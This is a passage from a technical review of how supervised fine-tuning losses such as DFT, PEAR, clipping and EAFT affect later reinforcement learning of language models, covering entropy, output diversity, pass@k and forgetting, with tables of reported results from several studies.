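*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers the extreme case, in which the starting policy exactly matches the one-hot target of standard SFT. The KL penalty grows with the ratio of a token's new probability to its starting one. Every token except the target would start at zero, so giving any of them some probability would make the penalty infinite, and RL could not change the policy.

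Zhao and colleagues treat SFT and RL as two parts of one process that pulls the model toward the examples while a KL penalty keeps it near the base model. SFT supplies an amount β of the pull, and RL supplies the rest. They prove that the combined objective equals a constant from the SFT stage plus an RL-like objective with a KL penalty centered on the SFT target. For a finite β, that target is found by multiplying the base model's probability for the example token by e^β, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. If the example token is "your", with a base probability of 0.15, and β is 2, its target probability is 0.57, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Standard SFT corresponds to an infinite β.

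The derivation is correct, but it applies to the one-hot target, which a trained model never quite reaches. The real penalty is therefore finite, although it can be large.

A finite β can still leave very little probability for other words. Zhao and colleagues set β to 10 for one model and 20 for the other. In the example with "your", a β of 10 leaves all other words a combined probability of about 1 in 3,900, and a β of 20 leaves them about 1 in 86 million. For a token that was already plausible, these targets are almost the same as the standard SFT target.

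The second stage of the derivation also rewards matching the example's token, whereas actual RL rewards any response with a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two stages correspond only in form. Many RL runs don't use a KL penalty, including Aphale and Liu's main runs and those of Chen and colleagues. The argument applies to all SFT with one-hot targets, so it gives no reason to expect DFT to do worse than the standard loss.

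### When penalties favor the dominant answer

RL can also raise the probability of a response it has never sampled by penalizing the responses it has sampled, but this may not help the rarer alternatives. When GRPO penalizes a token, it lowers that token's logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase.

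*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a squeezing effect and argues that it is worse when the distribution is already concentrated. The table shows one penalty applied to a policy with three options, using a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training.

| Starting probabilities of A, B and C | Penalized option | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | C | 0.65, 0.25, 0.09 |
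| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | C | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | A | 0.89, 0.06, 0.06 |

In the second row, the probability of B falls by more than half, although B was neither sampled nor penalized. If B is the correct answer, penalizing the wrong answer C makes the model less likely to produce B.

But a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 rarely samples C. If A is wrong, most penalties fall on A and slowly shift probability to the alternatives, as in the third row. This may be why training on groups of failures raised pass@256 in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

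Huo and colleagues also tracked pass@128 on the 2025 AIME during GRPO and found that it didn't rise steadily, whether they trained on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. Squeezing would explain this, but so would other causes of lost diversity.

### Entropy and the limits of training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a close relation between a model's entropy H and its performance R during RL:

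R = −a·e^H + b

Here a and b are positive constants that the researchers fit to the data. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) interprets a as how efficiently training converts entropy into performance. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its predicted ceiling, b − a.

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training run, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. They conclude that models improve by using up entropy and stop improving when it runs out.

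The highest score the formula allows, b − a, doesn't depend on the starting entropy, although Aphale and Liu cite the work as showing that initial entropy determines this ceiling. With the same constants, a model that starts at an entropy of 0.6 can gain 0.82a and one that starts at 0.3 can gain only 0.35a, but the second starts closer to the same ceiling. A model narrowed by SFT would finish lower only if SFT had also changed a or b, and the formula doesn't imply that it does.

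The relation describes runs without entropy control. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an adjustable entropy bonus kept entropy near its starting value after an initial drop. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose and eventually exceeded that of a model trained without the bonus.

Cui and colleagues found something similar when they limited the updates that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code in the open-source training library verl, reports that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks after RL with their KL-Cov method, compared with 38.6 with GRPO. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2 with KL-Cov and 45.8 with GRPO. When entropy had leveled off under ordinary training, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov, so the models didn't have to use up their entropy to improve.

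But some loss of entropy is useful. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that early in RL, falling entropy in failed responses helped models learn effective reasoning patterns. Later, learning depended more on high-entropy tokens, especially those in responses with high overall probability and those near the ends of responses. A model that starts RL with low entropy may have lost useless variation, useful variation, or both.

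### Which updates lower entropy

Wang and colleagues' earlier rule, which compares a token's probability p with e⁻ᴴ, applies when only one logit changes. They also derived a version for a full GRPO step, which changes every logit. It gives each token a score S = p(H + log p) and compares this with the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its score is above this average and raises entropy if its score is below it. Penalties have the opposite effect.

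In the four-word example, the average score is 0.065. The table gives the approximate change in entropy per unit of step size.

| Word | Probability | If GRPO rewards it | If GRPO penalizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| the | 0.33 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| your | 0.15 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| that | 0.08 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

If rewards were unrelated to token probability, these effects on entropy would cancel out on average. Entropy falls when likely tokens also tend to earn rewards. Cui and colleagues measured this tendency as the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit, and found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training. A model that is usually right when it is confident will therefore tend to lose entropy during RL.

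Wang and colleagues tested the single-logit rule by removing some of the updates in training runs. In successful responses, removing the updates to relatively likely tokens (p above e⁻ᴴ) made entropy rise uncontrollably, and removing the updates to less likely tokens made it fall continuously. Both effects reversed direction in failed responses, as the rule predicts.

They then used their scores to ignore the most extreme updates in failed responses. On 500 held-out problems, this raised the pass@8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL from 76.8% to 80.2%. Ordinary GRPO left more problems that the model always or never solved than this method did, so a loss of entropy during RL can itself reduce the number of mixed groups.

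These findings are the best reason to expect a narrow starting model to affect RL. Rewards raise entropy mainly when an unlikely token appears in a successful response. A narrow model samples fewer unlikely tokens, so RL is less likely to broaden it. But sampling more unlikely tokens helps only if they lead to useful solutions. When Aphale and Liu added entropy by spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, the model did worse in RL.

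### RL narrows models too

A model that starts with varied outputs may still lose that variety if RL itself concentrates probability. Much of the evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, which compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

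RL increased the number of problems with success rates near 1, but also the number with a success rate of 0. The base model could solve almost all the 2024 AIME problems that the RL-trained model could solve. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When Yue and colleagues read the responses to 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

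They also raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model, so low entropy could explain only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty didn't preserve the model's range either. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

SFT had the opposite effect in one of their comparisons. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed the base model at every number of attempts they tested. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve, provided training gives enough weight to the unfamiliar steps that confidence weighting downweights.

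Other researchers dispute that RL generally narrows models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that RL-trained models usually improved on pass@5 and pass@10 as well as pass@1. When pass@5 or pass@10 fell, pass@1 tended to fall too. But the two results are compatible, because the losses Yue and colleagues found often appeared only with many more attempts.

Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models trained with RL but no SFT lost little output diversity. On creative writing, these models kept about 100% of the base model's diversity. However, the training didn't reward creative writing, so the result is weak evidence about tasks on which RL does reinforce particular answers.

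Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but reject the conclusion that the model learns nothing new from RL. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but can still concentrate the model's output and make solutions to other problems rarer.

In their experiment, most of the benefit of RL came early. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

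Some of these apparent gains could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. The improvement from training only on all-failure groups is better evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the full method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea barely changed pass@256 on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems.

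If RL eventually narrows most models' outputs, starting with varied outputs matters mainly early in training, while the model is still sampling different approaches. Low initial diversity does the most harm when the model's preferred approach fails and the model doesn't sample a better one during that period. If the preferred approach already works, low initial diversity may reduce final accuracy only slightly or not at all.

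## Results after identical reinforcement learning

The most direct test of the claim is to fine-tune copies of one model on the same examples with different losses, apply the same RL to each copy, and compare the final scores. Wang and colleagues did this in their PriFT study, as did Zhang and colleagues in their work on preparing models for RL.

Three other studies kept the standard loss. Aphale and Liu varied the length of SFT. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with and without prior SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) varied the number, length and repetition of the examples. These studies can show that narrow models make poor starting points for RL, but not that confidence weighting makes models narrow.

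| Study | What differed before RL | Model sizes (parameters) | RL | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The loss | 1.5 and 8 billion | DAPO, 100 steps, 32 or 16 rollouts per problem | One RL run per start |
| Zhang and colleagues | The loss | 0.6 to 8 billion | GRPO, same budget for every start | One score per loss |
| Aphale and Liu | Passes over the data | 3 and 6.7 billion | GRPO, 400 steps, 8 rollouts | Three seeds |
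| Qu and colleagues | SFT or no SFT | 4 billion | GRPO, 1,000 steps, 8 rollouts | One run per start |
| Kang and colleagues | Examples and passes | 4 to 12 billion | GRPO | Hundreds of models |

### DFT, standard SFT and frozen weights

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their 100,000 NuminaMath examples and then trained each version with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of tokens the model rarely samples. The RL stage used 17,398 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty for overlong responses.

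The experiment compared four starting points for reinforcement learning: standard SFT, DFT, DFT's formula with frozen token weights, and a frozen cutoff. The cutoff gives a token full weight if at least half of the original model's probability lies on tokens no more likely than it, and zero weight otherwise. Scores are percentages averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Start | Avg@16 before RL | Avg@16 after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
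|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Standard SFT | 17.84 | 32.22 | 50.28 | 61.58 |
| | DFT | 31.41 | 35.22 | 54.23 | 59.13 |
| | Frozen weights | 31.38 | 38.64 | 63.71 | 65.96 |
| | Frozen cutoff | 32.69 | 38.96 | 64.52 | 67.23 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Standard SFT | 23.22 | 42.67 | 55.03 | 70.24 |
| | DFT | 36.36 | 39.63 | 57.41 | 59.40 |
| | Frozen weights | 36.65 | 46.23 | 63.77 | 70.16 |
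| | Frozen cutoff | 39.21 | 47.65 | 65.58 | 67.58 |

RL raised single-attempt accuracy (Avg@16) far less after DFT than after standard SFT, by 3.8 points against 14.4 on the smaller model and 3.3 against 19.5 on the larger one. But DFT started more than 13 points ahead on both models, so the final scores matter more. On the smaller model, DFT finished 3.0 points ahead on Avg@16 and 2.5 points behind on Pass@16. On the larger model, it finished behind on both, by 3.0 and 10.8 points. Its final Pass@16 of 59.40 was also below the 66.40 that Qwen3-8B-Base scored before any fine-tuning.

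Part of standard SFT's large gain from RL only restored accuracy that the model had lost during SFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this accounted for the first 6.7 points. RL also raises accuracy at temperature 1.0 by concentrating the output, which DFT had already done.

These effects can't fully explain DFT's small gain, because on both models DFT and frozen weights entered RL with almost the same single-attempt accuracy and so had the same room to improve. RL then added 7.3 points to the frozen-weight version of the smaller model, about twice DFT's gain, and 9.6 points to that of the larger one, about three times DFT's gain. Critics of DFT would expect this difference, since the frozen-weight models had started RL with Pass@16 scores 9.5 and 6.4 points higher than DFT's.

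Like the scores before RL, however, this comparison is evidence against DFT's online weights, not against favoring likely tokens in general. After RL, frozen weights gave higher single-attempt accuracy than standard SFT for both models. They also gave higher Pass@16 for the smaller model and matched standard SFT for the larger.

Pass@16 before RL does not explain every result either. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT started with a higher Pass@16 than standard SFT but scored far lower after RL. One possible reason is that the DFT model succeeded more consistently on the problems it could solve, so it may have produced fewer groups that mixed successes and failures. Wang and colleagues did not report how many groups were mixed.

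RL raised Pass@16 for all eight starting points. At least with 16 attempts, it did not cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found with many more attempts.

Each final score comes from a single RL run, which is the experiment's main weakness. Wang and colleagues repeated only the SFT stage with different seeds, and they did so on a different model, where Pass@16 varied by about one point. The 10.8-point gap on the larger model is much larger than that variation, but the 2.5-point gap on the smaller model amounts to about four AIME problems and could be chance.

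Every run also had the same computing budget, about seven hours on four GPUs, instead of being trained to convergence. The standard SFT model was improving faster, so a longer run might have erased DFT's lead on the smaller model. The RL stage also included a small KL penalty. If the penalty was measured from the starting checkpoint, as is usual, it would have made solutions that fine-tuning had made rare harder for any of the models to recover.

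### Training only on the likely tokens

Zhang and colleagues compared a wider range of losses on logic puzzles from SynLogic, a program that generates puzzles and checks the answers. Qwen3-8B generated about 100,000 correct solutions. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 base models on these solutions for one pass and then put the models through the same GRPO stage.

TopLogP is the standard loss with every token below a probability threshold left out, the same idea as ProFit. TopP applies the same kind of cutoff to DFT's objective. BottomLogP and BottomP train only on tokens below the threshold. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL for two model sizes, and pass@128 before RL for the smaller model, all in percent.

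| Loss | Tokens favored | 1.7 billion: pass@128 before RL | 1.7 billion: pass@1 | 4 billion: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | None | 20.00 | 22.50 → 30.00 | 10.00 → 42.50 |
| TopLogP | Likely | 56.25 | 20.00 → 10.00 | 33.75 → 58.76 |
| TopP | Likely | 56.25 | 13.75 → 18.75 | 37.50 → 42.50 |
| (1 − p^α)/α | Likely | 60.00 | 8.75 → 21.25 | 32.50 → 33.75 |
| TALR | Likely | 55.00 | 8.75 → 13.75 | 13.75 → 36.40 |
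| BottomLogP | Unlikely | 47.50 | 10.00 → 10.00 | 10.00 → 26.25 |
| BottomP | Unlikely | 56.25 | 3.75 → 16.25 | 32.50 → 38.75 |

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, TopLogP lost half its accuracy during RL and finished 20 points behind standard SFT. Zhang and colleagues use this result as their main warning, describing TopLogP as the loss with the best scores before RL and the worst result afterward. Their detailed scores don't fully support that description. Standard SFT had a slightly higher pass@1 before RL, BottomLogP tied with TopLogP at the end, and standard SFT with a strong KL penalty finished lower than both, at 8.75%.

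All four losses that favor likely tokens and both losses that favor unlikely tokens finished below standard SFT on this model. Discarding or shrinking part of the training signal seems to have hurt the model regardless of which tokens were affected, so the results support the critics less strongly than those for the likely-token losses alone would suggest.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, TopLogP finished 16 points above standard SFT, TopP tied with it, and the other two confidence-weighted losses finished below it. TopLogP was therefore among the best preparations for RL at this size, although it was among the worst at the other size, where the model was trained on the same solutions.

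Lost coverage is also a doubtful explanation for TopLogP's failure. Before RL, the smaller model solved 56.25% of the puzzles within 128 attempts after TopLogP, but only 20.00% after standard SFT. Some of these figures must be unreliable, though, because the reported pass@8 for standard SFT is 27.50%, higher than its pass@128, which is impossible if both come from the same evaluation. Most scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of about 80 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little.

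### Weighting a token by what follows it

Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the model that wrote the examples (the generator) and the model being trained. The generator may follow a correct step with others that the trained model would almost never write. During RL, the trained model writes the first step and then continues in its own way, so training on the generator's continuation has prepared it for steps it won't write.

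Their method, PEAR, gives a token less weight when the rest of the example is implausible for the model. For each token, let r be the model's probability divided by the generator's. The weight on the token at position t is the product of the ratios for all the tokens after it, with a small discount for distance:

Gₜ = γⁿ⁻ᵗ · rₜ₊₁ · rₜ₊₂ · … · rₙ

Here n is the length of the response and γ is 0.999. A product of hundreds of ratios can easily become extremely large or close to zero, so PEAR limits each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35 and the final weight to between about 0.00005 and 148. If the ratios for 30 later tokens are all at the lower limit, the weight falls to about 0.09. Other versions compute one weight for each block of tokens or for the whole response.

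PEAR resembles confidence weighting because it computes its weights from the model in training and gives more weight to text that this model is likely to produce. But a token's weight does not depend on that token's own probability. If a model rarely opens a proof with a substitution but can complete such a proof once it has started, PEAR gives the opening step its full weight, whereas DFT gives it very little. PEAR also compares the model's probabilities with the generator's, so a step with a probability of 0.2 under both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't reduce the weight of the tokens before it.

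If we ignore the discount and the limits, and assume that the data contain only correct responses sampled from the generator, this weighting gives each token an average weight equal to the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from that point, divided by the generator's chance. This is because each continuation appears in the data in proportion to the generator's probability for it, and multiplying by the ratios replaces that probability with the model's own.

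In the earlier dataset, 60% of proofs begin by squaring both sides and 40% with a substitution. Suppose the model opens with squaring 90% of the time, but correctly completes only 30% of those proofs, compared with 60% of the proofs it begins with a substitution. Suppose also that the generator is equally good at both. PEAR would pull the probabilities of the two openings toward 43% and 57%, in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.6. This would raise the substitution well above its current 10%, whereas DFT would push it toward zero. PEAR's targets shift as the model improves, but they don't depend on how often the model already chooses each opening, so PEAR lacks this part of DFT's feedback loop.

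Zhang and colleagues also weighted each token by its own ratio alone, to test whether looking ahead matters. They trained four Qwen3 base models on 100,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, then applied GRPO. The table shows average accuracy after RL, in percent.

| Parameters | Standard SFT | One-step ratio | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.7 billion | 23 | 18 | 26 |
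| 4 billion | 39 | 38 | 44 |
| 8 billion | 36 | 30 | 41 |

One-step weighting finished below standard SFT on three of the four models. It is a poor stand-in for methods such as DFT, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as a generic form of them. They limited the one-step ratios in the same way as PEAR's, so the weights could vary only between 0.92 and 1.35, while DFT's can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A loss this close to standard SFT should not lower scores after RL by 5 or 6 points. Either small changes in SFT have large effects later, or single RL runs vary by several points. If single runs vary that much, PEAR's leads of 3 to 5 points are also less certain, though PEAR leads on all four models.

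They also compared PEAR with DFT, and PEAR scored higher after RL on three mathematics competitions and on the puzzles. This comparison varies only the loss, but it shows that PEAR prepares a model for RL better than DFT does, and doesn't show that DFT is worse than standard SFT.

PEAR's largest gain in mathematics came on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on the output of its R1 model. After RL, this model averaged 14% accuracy when it started from standard SFT and 39% when it started from PEAR. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain to an unusually large mismatch between this model and the Qwen model that generated the training examples.

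PEAR also helped when the RL stage used different puzzles from the SFT stage. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 2.8% without SFT, 13.1% after standard SFT and 38.3% after PEAR.

The gains varied across versions of the method. In the SynLogic experiment, one PEAR run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 20.00% before RL to 45.00% after, while another fell from 32.50% to 22.50%, below standard SFT. Standard SFT with a light KL penalty reached 42.75%, nearly matching the better of those two runs. Versions with one weight per block of four or eight tokens did best, at 60.00% and 68.75%.

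PEAR's results fit the mismatch explanation at least as well as the diversity explanation, so they don't show that PEAR works by preserving diversity. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model solved a wider range of problems after PEAR and RL (57% within 64 attempts) than after standard SFT and RL (40%). But before RL, the PEAR versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a lower pass@128 on the puzzles than the TopLogP version, even though the better PEAR version scored far higher after RL. There is little direct evidence on variety, though PEAR and standard SFT models used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" about equally often.

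### Longer fine-tuning with the standard loss

Aphale and Liu kept the loss the same and varied only the length of SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saved checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data, and trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. They did the same with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. During RL, they tested each model every 50 steps, using 20 samples for each of 40 programming problems. They also ran a larger evaluation before and after RL, with 128 samples per problem. The figures are averages over three seeds.

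| Model | Passes | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before and after RL (128 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 → 0.597 |
| | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 → 0.643 |
| | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 → 0.594 |
| | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 → 0.566 |
| | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 → 0.553 |
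| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 → 0.841 |
| | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 | 0.860 → 0.884 |
| | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 | 0.852 → 0.870 |
| | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 → 0.875 |

On the Qwen model, more SFT raised pass@1 before RL but lowered the peak pass@10 during RL from 0.806 to 0.481. Developers often choose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, which here was the worst one for RL. The share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts (pass@64) hardly changed, staying between 0.897 and 0.932. Aphale and Liu conclude that the model could still produce solutions after longer SFT but sampled them less reliably.

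The larger evaluation shows a much smaller effect. After RL, the models with the least and most SFT scored 0.597 and 0.553, a gap of less than two problems out of 40, and the best result came from 1.9 passes. The most heavily fine-tuned model's final score of 0.553 is also above the supposed peak of 0.481 in the smaller evaluation. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain this difference, so the two evaluations may have used different settings. The model with the most SFT still scored lowest in both.

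DeepSeek-Coder showed no such decline. Every version improved slightly during RL, and the final scores were close together. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to DeepSeek-Coder's higher success rate, which kept it well above the level at which most GRPO groups stop providing a learning signal. Low entropy did not predict failure across the two models. DeepSeek-Coder still did well with an entropy of 0.185 after the longest SFT, which was lower than the 0.227 of the Qwen version with the highest peak score.

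Within the Qwen runs, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with entropy before RL and −0.75 with pass@1. These correlations can't separate entropy from the other effects of long SFT, such as memorization, because they all change together. The entropy figure also covers only the model's prediction for the first token of its response, not the later positions where it chooses between methods.

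Two attempts to fix the problem failed, each tested with a single seed. Adding a KL penalty during RL lowered the peak from 0.824 to 0.684 for the shortest SFT and from 0.527 to 0.461 for the longest. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01, the same value that Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used. With label smoothing, which spreads part of each training target evenly over the vocabulary, the longest-trained model had the highest pass@1 before RL (0.600) but the lowest peak during RL (0.214).

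### Fine-tuning on solutions to very hard problems

Qu and colleagues studied problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. RL has almost nothing to reinforce on such problems, so example solutions should be especially useful. To create them, they gave the model the opening of a written solution, let it finish, and kept a successful attempt. They then fine-tuned the model on the opening and completion together for three passes.

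When Qu and colleagues started RL from this model, its entropy collapsed and stayed low. It solved almost no more of the hard problems than a model trained with RL from the start. They argue that the model rarely samples correct solutions to hard problems, and that a low-entropy model keeps sampling near-copies of the same failed attempt.

The scores on the hard problems suggest that SFT hurt performance. RL without SFT reached a pass@1 of 13.55% and a pass@16 of 32.89%. The version with SFT on solutions the model had partly written itself scored 5.14% and 24.50%, and the version with SFT on the complete written solutions scored 2.00% and 12.37%. Qu and colleagues describe the scores for the two SFT versions as coming from before RL in one place and after RL in another, so it is unclear which is correct.

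Standard SFT failed here on examples that confidence weighting would have treated differently. The written openings contained steps that the model was very unlikely to produce, and the standard loss pushes hardest on such steps. The case supports the claim that a collapsed model explores badly, but it is not a reason to prefer the standard loss to DFT.

When Qu and colleagues stopped SFT on the written solutions early to avoid memorization, entropy stayed high, but the model could no longer write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions, and RL from that start also did not work well.

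Using the openings as hints instead of training targets did work. Their method, POPE, includes the opening in the prompt for some RL attempts and trains the model only on what it generates itself. The model's pass@16 on the hard problems reached 42.53% without hints.

### Predicting the result before RL

RL costs far more than SFT, so developers would like to know in advance which checkpoint will do best. They usually assume that the highest score after SFT is a good guide. In support of this, *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (2026) cites evidence that stronger SFT models consistently finish ahead after large-scale RL.

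Kang and colleagues tested the assumption on hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores after SFT explained 43% of the variation in scores after RL, leaving more than half unexplained.

Repeating the SFT examples was one source of error in predicting scores after RL from scores after SFT. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the same data, but scores after RL stopped improving after two. On Qwen3-4B, more SFT raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL. Still, in most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples gave higher scores than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

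Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly during SFT but led to clearly lower scores after RL than training on a random selection. Kang and colleagues note that short solutions are easier to learn and closer to what the model would write by itself. Choosing them therefore resembles confidence weighting, except that it acts on whole examples and also removes long chains of reasoning. Losing those long chains may be the real cause of the lower scores after RL.

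Pass@k with a large k and the loss on held-out reasoning examples both predicted the final score better. The rationale for using pass@k is that GRPO helps the model reliably find solutions it could already find occasionally. The held-out loss began to rise when SFT had gone on too long. Using these measures increased the share of variation in the final score that could be explained by up to 50 percentage points.

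It is less clear that they work for comparing different training losses. DFT would almost certainly have a worse held-out loss, because it makes some reference tokens very improbable, as GOLD did. But a high loss caused by DFT's weighting may not mean the same thing as a high loss caused by too many passes over the data.

Pass@k before RL predicted final accuracy in some of these comparisons but not others. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the four versions of the smaller model ranked the same by pass@16 before RL as by final accuracy. On the larger model, DFT had a higher pass@16 than standard SFT but finished with lower accuracy. In the SynLogic experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the losses with the highest pass@128 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model all finished below standard SFT.

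## The rival view that unlikely tokens do the damage

Some researchers think that training on unlikely tokens does more harm than down-weighting them. Standard SFT makes its largest updates on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and these researchers think the updates overwrite useful knowledge before RL begins. If so, a loss that limits these updates should give RL a better starting point.

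*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) argues most directly that unlikely tokens do the damage. It claims that these tokens produce large gradients because they depart far from what the model already knows. Those gradients help the model fit a small set of expert examples quickly, but they damage broader abilities the model needs to explore during RL. Limiting the updates from unlikely tokens reduced forgetting on tasks unlike the training examples by 11.54% compared with standard SFT, and improved performance after RL by 7.09% on agent benchmarks. The model's internal representations also changed less during fine-tuning.

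Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about RL itself in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They find that unlikely tokens dominate RL updates and hinder learning from likely ones.

This reasoning resembles the rationale for DFT, which also cancels the strong pull toward unlikely tokens. But the clipping result comes from a comparison with standard SFT, and clipping limits the influence of unlikely tokens differently from DFT.

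### How clipping limits an update

Clipping is a standard way to keep RL updates small, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies it to SFT. Let r be a target token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of a round of updates. The method, PSFT, maximizes min(r, 1 + ε), where ε sets the clipping limit. At the start of a round, r is 1, so the gradient is the same as in standard SFT. Once r exceeds 1 + ε, the token contributes no gradient until the next round.

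With ε = 0.28, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.013 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 would need a probability above 1 to reach the limit, so clipping never affects it. The rule therefore mostly restrains unlikely tokens, but it doesn't give them a permanently low weight. A token that grows by 28% per round needs about 16 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

DFT slows the learning of unlikely tokens much more than clipping does. It pushes up a token with probability 0.001 about a tenth as hard as one with probability 0.01, whereas clipping allows both probabilities to grow by the same percentage in each round. Clipping also leaves small updates almost unchanged. If the same context recurs with different continuations and the updates stay within the limit, the model's probabilities still tend toward the frequencies in the data.

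In the PSFT experiments, the clipping limit mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check or a new approach. The model learned to use these words gradually, over several passes. Without clipping, entropy stayed higher, but the gradients were large and unstable and test scores fluctuated widely. A moderate limit of 0.28 balanced stability and performance well.

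### When an example contradicts a confident model

Diao and colleagues blame a narrower group of tokens for forgetting. They use the term "confident conflict" for a position where the model strongly prefers one token but the example contains another, so the model's entropy and the target token's probability are both low. The target tokens at these positions were often names, rare technical terms or noise. The model's own samples contain few such conflicts, and they offer this as a reason why RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

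In a pilot experiment, leaving out tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability almost eliminated the decline in general ability. EAFT, the entropy-weighted loss proposed in the same work, keeps every token but gives little weight to confident conflicts, where the model strongly expects a different token.

The table shows average scores on three general tests after the models trained on mathematics.

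| Model | Before training | Standard SFT | DFT | TALR | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.7 |

EAFT preserved general ability best on all three models, and its mathematics scores stayed within about one point of standard SFT's. It showed a similar advantage after training on medical questions and on tool use.

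DFT's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Diao and colleagues warn that weights based only on probability may amplify harmful updates from confident conflicts, but DFT shrinks those updates. For example, if the target token has a probability of 0.01 and another token has 0.99, DFT gives the target a weight of 0.01 and EAFT gives it about 0.02. Yet DFT caused more forgetting than standard SFT on two of the three models, so shrinking updates from unlikely tokens is not enough to prevent forgetting.

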